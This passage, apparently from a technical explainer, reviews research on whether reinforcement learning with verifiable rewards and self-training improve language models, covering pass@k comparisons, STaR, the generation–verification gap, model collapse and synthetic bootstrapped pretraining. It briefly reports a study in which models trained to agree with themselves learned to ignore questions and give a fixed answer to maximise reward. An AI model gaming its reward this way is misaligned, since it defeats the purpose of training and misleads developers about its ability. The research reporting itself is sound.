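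Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. At 256 attempts on the new problems, three scored very slightly higher than the base model and three scored lower. Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve therefore depends on the algorithm and the length of training. The trained models' large lead at one attempt nearly disappears at 256, and this finding is more dependable.

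### Whether the answers were already there

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Results were similar on a sample of programming problems, except that the trained model solved one problem the base model missed.

Yue and colleagues then examined the solutions themselves using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the base model. For each of two AIME problems, they collected 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's answers. The researchers concluded that the base model was already likely to write solutions of this kind.

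Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over every token, so it can easily hide a rare but decisive step. If a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one idea, expressed in a token that the base model would choose once in 1,000 times, that token adds $\ln(1000)/1000$, or about 0.007, to the average loss, which raises the perplexity by 0.7 percent. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, although the base model would almost never find the solution.

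The experiment gave a different result for distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on answers written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It scored well above the base model no matter how many attempts the models were given. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned model had learned new ways of reasoning from R1.

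Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning more closely by applying both to the same base model with the same dataset of mathematics problems. On the Minerva test, the reinforcement-trained model solved 40.8 percent of problems with one attempt at each, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9 percent and the reinforcement-trained model 55.2 percent. Across six tests, the reinforcement-trained model had a net loss of solvable problems on four, and the fine-tuned model had no net loss on any.

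Distillation cannot explain how the strongest models improve, because they have no stronger teacher. It also does not explain how the teacher got its ability. Much of R1's skill came from reinforcement learning on a base model far larger than the models distilled from R1.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 12 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024 attempts. A base model's high score at 1,024 attempts could therefore be partly due to guessing.

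Yue and colleagues had checked whether the base model was just guessing. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could sometimes answer them without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. On the hardest grade-school problems, the base model had one for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. These checks show that the base model's successes were not all guesses, but they cover few of the difficult problems, where guessing matters most.

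In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller DeepSeek model judged each solution several times.

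The base model caught up again by the ordinary measure, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter one on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because the problems it was trained on all had whole-number answers and included no physics.

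The result depends on the judge, and Wen and colleagues call this dependence a key limitation. They read some of the solutions it rejected and agreed that these contained serious errors. But a judge trained on long, orderly solutions might still favor solutions written in a trained model's style.

Their programming results avoid this difficulty, since code is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than the model it started from on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with two other models on the same benchmark. Differences in training may explain the conflicting results, in which case no single answer holds for reinforcement learning in general.

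Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly 20 percent of the time, and that sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 10 percent of the time. The average reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. GRPO would give solutions with sound reasoning an average advantage of $(0.90-0.26)/0.44 \approx 1.46$ and those with flawed reasoning about −0.36, so sound reasoning would become more common.

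This mechanism needs some sound solutions to start with, and it stops once every answer in a group is right. After 400 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the mastered training questions correctly every time, but typically only about 70 percent of those correct answers rested on sound reasoning.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. In 2025, researchers at the chip company Nvidia described a long training run called ProRL, which started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and covered logic puzzles, science and programming as well as mathematics. They periodically made the latest model the new reference for the drift penalty, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. They reported that the trained model produced solutions and patterns of reasoning that the starting model had not shown.

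*The Invisible Leash?* shares four authors with ProRL but reports a less favourable result. Wu and colleagues tested the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model on about 3,400 questions, giving each model thousands of tries on most of them. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

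Results varied widely by task. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the starting model succeeded 12 percent of the time with one attempt and the ProRL model 96 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, 40 percent to 30. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried.

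Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Given two identical models, one would solve the problem and the other wouldn't 46 percent of the time. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and there were 48 gains and 175 losses.

### Problems chosen because base models fail

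Older tests leave little room for a trained model to solve anything new, because many base models can already solve nearly all the problems in 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore built a test from problems that small models fail. They started with 53,682 problems, removed those whose answers a program might misjudge, and kept hard ones that at least one of two stronger OpenAI models could solve. The final set has 181 problems that at least one of the tested models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that no base model solved. The problems are high-school mathematics, with a median difficulty for humans of only 4 out of 10.

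Four models trained by reinforcement learning then had 1,024 attempts at the problems that their own starting models had failed:

| Model | Training method | Failed by starting model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
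| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

Distillation did far better, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the models being compared had different starting points. The four reinforcement learning runs began with models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so they had to improve on whatever distillation had added. The Qwen3 models began as ordinary base models.

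Choosing problems this way also favours the trained model. The starting model solved none of them, so the trained model can only match or beat it, and some of the starting model's failures were bad luck. A model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60 percent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 40 percent chance of solving it in another 1,024. Researchers would have to give the starting models a second set of attempts to find out how much of the 5 to 21 percent is due to training rather than luck.

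Results for Skywork-OR1 depend heavily on which problems are tested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it solved a fifth of the problems that its starting model could not. On a broad set of questions, Wu and colleagues found that it could newly solve 26 and could no longer solve 86. Both results can be right, because the model appears to have improved on some hard problems while no longer solving others that its starting model solved only rarely.

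### Combining known skills

A model may be able to do each step of a problem without being able to combine them. Similarly, a person who can reverse a word and can replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet may still make mistakes doing both in their head. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills, the combination could be a new ability even though the model already had each skill.

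Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by having a model predict how functions would transform strings of letters. They conclude that models do acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing those they already have.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes a common doubt about such results, that the base model may have seen the combination somewhere in its training text. The researchers pretrained a small model only on chains of simple symbol-replacement rules, so they knew everything it had seen. They then trained it by rewarding correct final answers. After this training, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on its own successful answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

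Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new methods emerge in a similarly controlled experiment. They taught a small Qwen model arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by undoing the operations in reverse order. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model to work only forwards, one to work only backwards, and one to choose between the methods at random. All three solved about 80 percent of short problems.

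The models' scores then diverged during reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forwards-only model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backwards-only model at about 50, while the model that knew both methods exceeded 95 percent because it learned which problems suit which method. This gain is close to pure elicitation, meaning that training made an existing ability reliable, because a model that picks at random between two methods will already pick the right one at least once in five attempts 97 percent of the time. The trained models also became better at carrying out methods they already knew, but only when the training problems were harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning.

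Researchers differ in what they count as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat longer chains of familiar steps as an improvement to an existing method, while Yuan and colleagues treat new combinations as new skills. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse the ability to combine skills with the ability to handle longer problems. They separate the two using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 2, 5 and 7 can reach 24 with $(5+7)\times 2$. Each solution has a structure, so researchers can see whether a model has learned a new structure or is only handling more numbers.

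For developers, the choice of training problems may matter more than whether the result is called a new ability. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the separate skills, but that training on the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

### Searches that depend on earlier searches

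To find the nationality of a film's director, a model with a search tool must first find out who directed the film. If the director's name appears only in the result of that first search, repeated attempts limited to one search each won't help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore vary both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each.

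Researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 200 questions, and another with supervised fine-tuning on example searches and answers for the same questions. They then tested the models on 100 new questions that needed two dependent searches. With one attempt per question, the starting model succeeded 36.3 percent of the time and the reinforcement-trained model 33.5 percent. With 64 attempts, the reinforcement-trained model solved 81 questions, the starting model 77 and the fine-tuned model 73. The reinforcement-trained model therefore overtook the starting model as attempts increased, which is the reverse of the Tsinghua pattern.

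The lead of four questions is weak evidence. The reinforcement-trained model gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the same model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence, since the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

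Fine-tuning on examples does not always widen the range of problems a model can solve, although distillation did so in the Tsinghua experiment. Zhai and colleagues built their examples from a fixed template, and the fine-tuned model's searches became much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the reinforcement-trained one.

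On all five questions that only the reinforcement-trained model solved, the starting model had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly in the next search. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, meaning that training made useful ways of reading the search results more common without adding new ones. They still call this an expansion of capability, because the trained model solved questions that the starting model had not solved in 64 attempts. By that standard, an ability can count as new even if the model already had every skill it requires.

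### When reliability becomes ability

Many of these experiments support the claim that the base model could have produced the trained model's answer. Training may still have added something, since any base model could produce any proof with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would also succeed eventually, but they base their argument on 128 or 1,024 attempts being enough.

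Whether 1,024 attempts are practical depends on the task. At 10,000 tokens each, they take about 10 million tokens, which is within the range that OpenAI's model used for each of its mathematical results in October 2026. That many attempts would be wildly excessive for a question to a chatbot, particularly if the user could not tell which answer was right.

Long tasks make the inference weaker still. Suppose that a task consists of steps that must all succeed, that the base model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and that training raises this to 98 percent:

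| Steps in the task | Base model succeeds | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 | 36% |
| 200 | 1 in 24 billion billion | 1.8% |

The base model gets a single step right at least once in five attempts 99.97 percent of the time, so a pass@k test of individual steps would show no gain from training. But the trained model completes the 50-step task about once in three attempts, while the base model would need about 70,000. Training made the task practical, which counts as a capability gain under the definition used here, and it did so entirely by making existing skills more reliable.

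The calculation assumes that nobody can check the steps along the way. If a program could check each one, the base model could repeat the failed steps and finish all 50 in about 63 tries. Real tasks fall between these two cases. A programmer's tests catch some mistakes early, while a wrong assumption in a research project may go unnoticed for weeks. Models can also notice and repair their own errors, which raises their chance of success on long tasks above the figures in the table.

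Losing rare successes can also limit later training. In the two-problem example, the trained model can no longer solve problem B, and further training with GRPO cannot restore that ability because every answer in every group will be wrong. A developer who wants successive improvements that build on each other might do better with a model that scores slightly lower on a single attempt but still solves B occasionally.

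### From small open models to frontier training

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this kind use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion. The training runs are also short. Yue and colleagues' longest run with Qwen2.5-7B generated about 460,000 answers, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. These experiments also include few of the long tasks with tools that take up much of frontier companies' post-training.

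Greater scale could change the result in either direction. A larger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, and a company that can run a hundred times as many attempts can learn from successes that are a hundred times rarer. But a stronger base model also leaves less to discover on any fixed test. Wu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 2,950 questions and found that, after reinforcement learning, it solved only 8 that its starting model could not and failed 23 that its starting model could solve. It had little room to improve, since the starting model already solved more than four-fifths of the questions.

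The mechanism should carry over to larger models better than the numbers, since this kind of training can reinforce only what a model manages to produce, whatever its size. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found in small models after a few hundred steps need not apply to a much longer run on varied problems. They suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it.

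A direct test would give a frontier base model thousands of attempts at long tasks that its trained version can complete. If one attempt takes a million tokens, 1,024 attempts at a single task would take about a billion. Outside researchers could not run the test even if they had the money, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base models behind their products.

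## Models retrained on text they wrote themselves

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from answers it had written, but a program marked them against an answer key. Self-training is a broader version of the same idea. A developer picks the best of a model's output, retrains the model on it, usually by supervised fine-tuning, and repeats the process with the retrained model. How much the model can improve this way depends largely on how its output is judged. Researchers have tried using an answer key, having the model judge its own work, and skipping the judging entirely.

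### STaR

An early version of the loop for reasoning came from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and with questions that had known answers but mostly no worked solutions. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-J saw about ten worked examples, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
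2. A program kept the reasoning that ended in the known answer.
3. For each question GPT-J got wrong, the researchers gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. They then deleted the hint, so that the model appeared to have found the answer unaided.
4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, and used the result to start the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6 percent to 72.5 percent. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 60.0 percent for GPT-J and 73.0 percent for GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large. On GSM8K, the test of grade-school mathematics, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1 percent to 10.7 percent.

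In an experiment on addition without hints, the model stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent in a single round.

As with GRPO, a question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to training, so repeating the loop stops helping once the model solves no new questions. Hints are meant to prevent this, but on GSM8K they produced usable reasoning for only 0.5 percent of the training questions. The final model trained on 28.7 percent of the questions. The starting model also has to be able to answer some questions correctly, and GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on arithmetic.

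An answer key also lets some bad reasoning through. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the answer on 40 percent of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. Its guesses are right on another 12 percent of the questions, so 23 percent of the reasoning that the program keeps is unsound. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's attempts more random to collect more right answers, but the trained model got worse because more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning.

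People supplied the questions and answers for STaR. The paper suggests that the loop might work without those answers if researchers treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

### The generation–verification gap

Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, and a model may similarly be better at judging answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, worked out how much a model can gain from this difference. They define the generation–verification gap as

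$$\text{gap} = J(\text{filtered answers}) - J(\text{all answers})$$

where $J$ is average quality, such as the share of answers that are right. The gap measures how much the average rises when the model's own judgement decides which answers to keep.

Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that its judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the kept set is right and the gap is 24 percentage points. In terms of odds, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

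$$\frac{40}{60} \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} = \frac{16}{9}$$

A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a ratio of 1. The answers it keeps will still be 40 percent right, no matter how many it discards.

Besides having a useful judge, the model's answers to the same question must vary in quality, or the filter has nothing to choose between. Retraining must also make the new model's ordinary answers about as good as the filtered ones. If they fall short by at most $\varepsilon$, the model improves by at least the gap in quality between the filtered answers and the old model's ordinary answers, minus $\varepsilon$.

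Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. The models judged answers in several ways, such as scoring each from 1 to 10 with reasons. The gaps were much smaller than in the example above. In one comparison, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points with each of three ways of judging, and 3.7 points from keeping only answers that passed all three.

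With nearly every way of judging answers, the smallest models gained nothing, although they got some answers right. For larger models, the researchers also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example above, it would be 24 out of 60, or 40 percent. With some ways of judging, the relative gap rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing power used in pretraining doubled. A model that has had more pretraining can therefore gain more from judging its own work.

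The gain also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models could check answers well enough to benefit, but their gains were large. Filtering raised the share of puzzles solved by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8 to 25.8 percent.

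### Why the gap closes

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion parameters as for models with 72 billion.

The example above suggests why. The judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers, but this figure could arise in two ways. It might make random slips, so that every wrong answer has a 30 percent chance of getting through each time. Or it might have fixed blind spots, so that it always accepts the same 30 percent of wrong answers and always rejects the others. Likewise, it might reject a random 20 percent of right answers or always the same ones. If retraining reproduces the filtered answers perfectly, the results after the first round are very different:

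| Share of answers that are right | Random slips | Fixed blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% |
| After one round | 64% | 64% |
| After two rounds | 83% | 64% |
| After three rounds | 93% | 64% |

If the judge's blind spots are fixed, the first round removes every wrong answer it can recognise. The judge then accepts all the remaining answers, so the gap is zero even though 36 percent of the answers are wrong. Real judges presumably make both sorts of error. A model's blind spots as a judge are also likely to match its weaknesses as a writer, because the same weights produce both the answers and the judgments.

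The first round also removes the right answers that the judge always rejects, which may include unusual but correct solutions. Song and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Over the rounds, pass@k, the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, rose for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions.

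Part of the apparent gain in these experiments came from better formatting rather than judgement. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than their own filtered answers had. They had learned to put answers in the format the test required, so the scoring program stopped rejecting correct ones.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers can also have the model answer a question many times and reward whichever answer is most common, as the STaR paper suggested. Suppose a model gives the right answer to problem A 40 percent of the time and two wrong ones 35 and 25 percent of the time. On problem B, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. If training continues until the model always gives its most common answer, it will always get A right and lose the ability to solve B, while its average score on the two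 problems rises from 35 percent to 50.

This process is called sharpening because it strengthens preferences the model already has. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or on its confidence. Scores rose and then fell with every method. When the collapse happened depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy, and less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

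*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes an earlier finding that, after prolonged training that rewarded them for agreeing with themselves, reasoning models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer. This earns the highest possible reward because the model's answers always match.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that training on many problems at once can make up for some wrong votes. Among problems kept out of training whose majority answer was wrong at first, the majority became right after training about three times as often as chance variation would explain. Voting errors largely cancel out across many problems if they are scattered and specific to individual problems, but not if many problems share them, as with a widespread misconception. When the errors cancel out, the model learns from what the correct votes have in common. Training on true answers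 still produced a better final model than training on votes.

He and colleagues report preliminary evidence that models can keep improving for longer when their output is checked against something other than their own preferences. Some systems, for example, use a program to check the model's answers to problems it wrote itself.

### Higher scores and fewer solutions

Repeated self-training can raise a model's scores while making it worse in other ways, even when its answers are checked against an answer key. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this self-improvement reversal. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each round, a model gave 50 answers per problem, and the researchers used the known answers to sort them into right and wrong. They then either fine-tuned the model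 on its right answers, trained it to prefer right answers to wrong ones, or alternated between the two.

Scores on single attempts generally improved, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. Fine-tuning on right answers raised Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K by about 12 points, to 53.9 percent. The gains in programming were much smaller, at most about 5 points.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to solve harder problems by collecting the problems that a later version of Mistral-7B solved and the first-round version failed. They gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each, and it solved nearly all of them. This is weak evidence for the five-choice questions, where random guessing would almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts, but it is more convincing for mathematics and programming. The result agrees with the Tsinghua experiments on reinforcement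 learning.

The models' answers also became less varied with each round, in their wording, their meaning and the equations they used. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from a harder benchmark, two of the three methods reduced its accuracy. The third, training it to prefer right answers, raised its accuracy, but mostly on the easiest problems, so the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems widened.

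### Retraining without a judge

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, removed the judge altogether. They used two OLMo-2 models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters and publicly available training text. In each round, a model wrote a billion tokens, either from nothing or by continuing a few words of its original training text, and then trained on the result as if it were ordinary pretraining text. When the models wrote from nothing, their average scores on six benchmarks fell every round:

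| | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| After one round | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| After two rounds | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| After three rounds | 58.6 | 63.6 |

The researchers also tried keeping only the text that was most predictable to the 7-billion-parameter model, least predictable, or in between. None of these filters raised the model's average score above where it started. Filtering by predictability is a weak check on the text, because it can keep false sentences and discard true ones.

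As a control, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's training data. This raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's unchanged at 65.3. The real text was therefore better than the model's own, though for the larger model this meant only that its score didn't fall.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the reported gains from self-improvement probably come from "external intelligence" that people build into the process through carefully designed prompts and filters. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, since it includes no such process for comparison. It does show that a fairly capable model gains nothing from retraining on its own unselected text.

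There is at least one partial exception. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters temporarily improved at reasoning, mathematics and code after training on text it had written without a prompt. Training on ordinary text from a public collection did not have this effect. The paper attributes the improvement to the model's own text being concentrated on outputs to which it assigns the highest probability, which makes this another form of sharpening.

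### Model collapse

Small losses can accumulate if each generation of models is trained on text from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model first loses rare material, in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

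Sampling alone can remove rare topics from the training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare topic, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them is about the topic is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the next model has no training data on the topic and can't write about it, and neither can any later model.

The overall loss of variety is slower. Let $H$ be the chance that two randomly chosen documents are about different topics. If each generation learns perfectly from $M$ documents written by the last, then on average

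$$H_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)H$$

With 1,000 documents per generation, losing half of the variety takes about 690 generations, and with more documents it takes proportionally longer. Real models decline much faster because they also learn imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training procedure may introduce biases.

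To test this on language, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When every generation also received a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance declined only slightly. The method of generating text probably made the loss worse, because it searched for highly probable continuations and tended to leave out unusual ones.

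In most of these experiments, each model's writing replaced the earlier data, whereas companies usually add new text to what they already have. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices on small language models trained from scratch on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got worse and worse at predicting real stories. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each new set to them, the prediction error stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large collections of purely machine-written stories still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference.

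Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a simple mathematical model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data and adds a little error. If new data replace old, the errors add up in full. If data accumulate, the data from generation $i$ are only about $1/i$ of the total, so their error has $1/i$ of the effect, and its contribution to the squared error is about $1/i^2$:

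| Generations | Data replaced | Equally large, all machine-written | Original data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | grows forever | grows forever | at most 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of the first generation's error. Those in the last column stay below $\pi^2/6$, the sum of the infinite series $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$

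Even when the original data was kept, models in the same paper that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which machine-written text making up as little as 0.1 percent of the data can stop further improvement. This is compatible with the ceiling in the table, which limits the error to 1.64 times its starting value but does not imply that the model improves.

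### Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence that a model's own writing can improve its basic abilities without a stronger teacher. The paper starts from the fact that ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, although many are connected. For example, a research paper may describe a method, and a separate file may contain code that implements it.

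The method uses these connections in three steps:

1. Software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds pairs of documents with similar lists. The researchers drop pairs that share a long run of identical text, so that the model doesn't learn to copy.
2. They take a model that has already had ordinary pretraining on the same documents and train it to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
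3. This model receives documents from the collection and writes new, related ones. The researchers then pretrain a fresh model from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

One version of the writing model turned a review of coffeehouses in San Diego into both an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans and a promotional article comparing San Diego's coffee with New York's. The researchers had given it no instructions about how to vary the text.

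The test of the method compared three models, each with 3 billion parameters. The baseline trained on a limited set of real documents, repeated 20 times. The "oracle" trained on the same total number of tokens but with far more distinct real documents. The third model trained on the baseline's limited set plus the synthetic documents.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct real text available | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
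| Synthetic text | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Total training | 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Average accuracy, baseline | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Average accuracy, with synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Average accuracy, oracle | 53.2% | 57.1% |

Accuracy is the average over six question-answering tests. The synthetic text improved accuracy 42 percent as much as the oracle did in the smaller experiment and 48 percent as much in the larger one.

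The larger experiment is less impressive than the second percentage suggests. The whole improvement was 0.8 points. Yang and colleagues describe the oracle as having 20 times as much distinct text, but in the larger experiment they had only 482 billion tokens for it, which is closer to 10 times. They checked at a smaller scale that using the same text twice made almost no difference. The synthetic documents gave about half of the oracle's improvement in perplexity on ordinary web text in the smaller experiment, but only a sixth in the larger one.

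The comparison also leaves out some of the computation. All three models trained on the same number of tokens, but producing the synthetic documents took an earlier pretraining run, to create the model that wrote them, and thousands of processor-hours to generate the text. The method makes sense for a company that has computing power but has run out of real text, which would be better to train on if it were available.

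### Where the new signal comes from

This result is consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which holds that processing data cannot add information about its source. The theorem limits how much information the data contain, not how much of it a particular model learns. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) discusses the objection that training cannot create information a model lacks, and points to an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved on a factual task by training on its own rewordings of a text.

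In Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, the additional signal comes from the links between documents. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two related documents and $c$ the idea they have in common. Yang and colleagues write the probability of the second document given the first as

$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc$$

To predict $d_2$ well, a model has to infer what $d_1$ is about and then what else someone might write on that subject. Ordinary pretraining doesn't require this, because it doesn't train the model to predict one document from another. The synthetic documents put what the model learns this way into a form that ordinary pretraining can use. In principle, the links between documents were already in the original data, and the researchers say a better-designed model might learn them without help. Current models often miss even simple links. For example, a model trained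 on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A.

The experiment had some outside help from a small Alibaba embedding model, which chose the pairs of related documents and had presumably learned from text outside the collection. It only had to determine whether two documents were related. The researchers suggest that the main model could do this itself, but they did not test that.

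Synthetic documents also worked best as a supplement. In the larger experiment, doubling the synthetic text from 125 to 250 billion tokens made the model worse on every test but one. Factual errors appeared in 8.7 percent of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8 percent of real ones.

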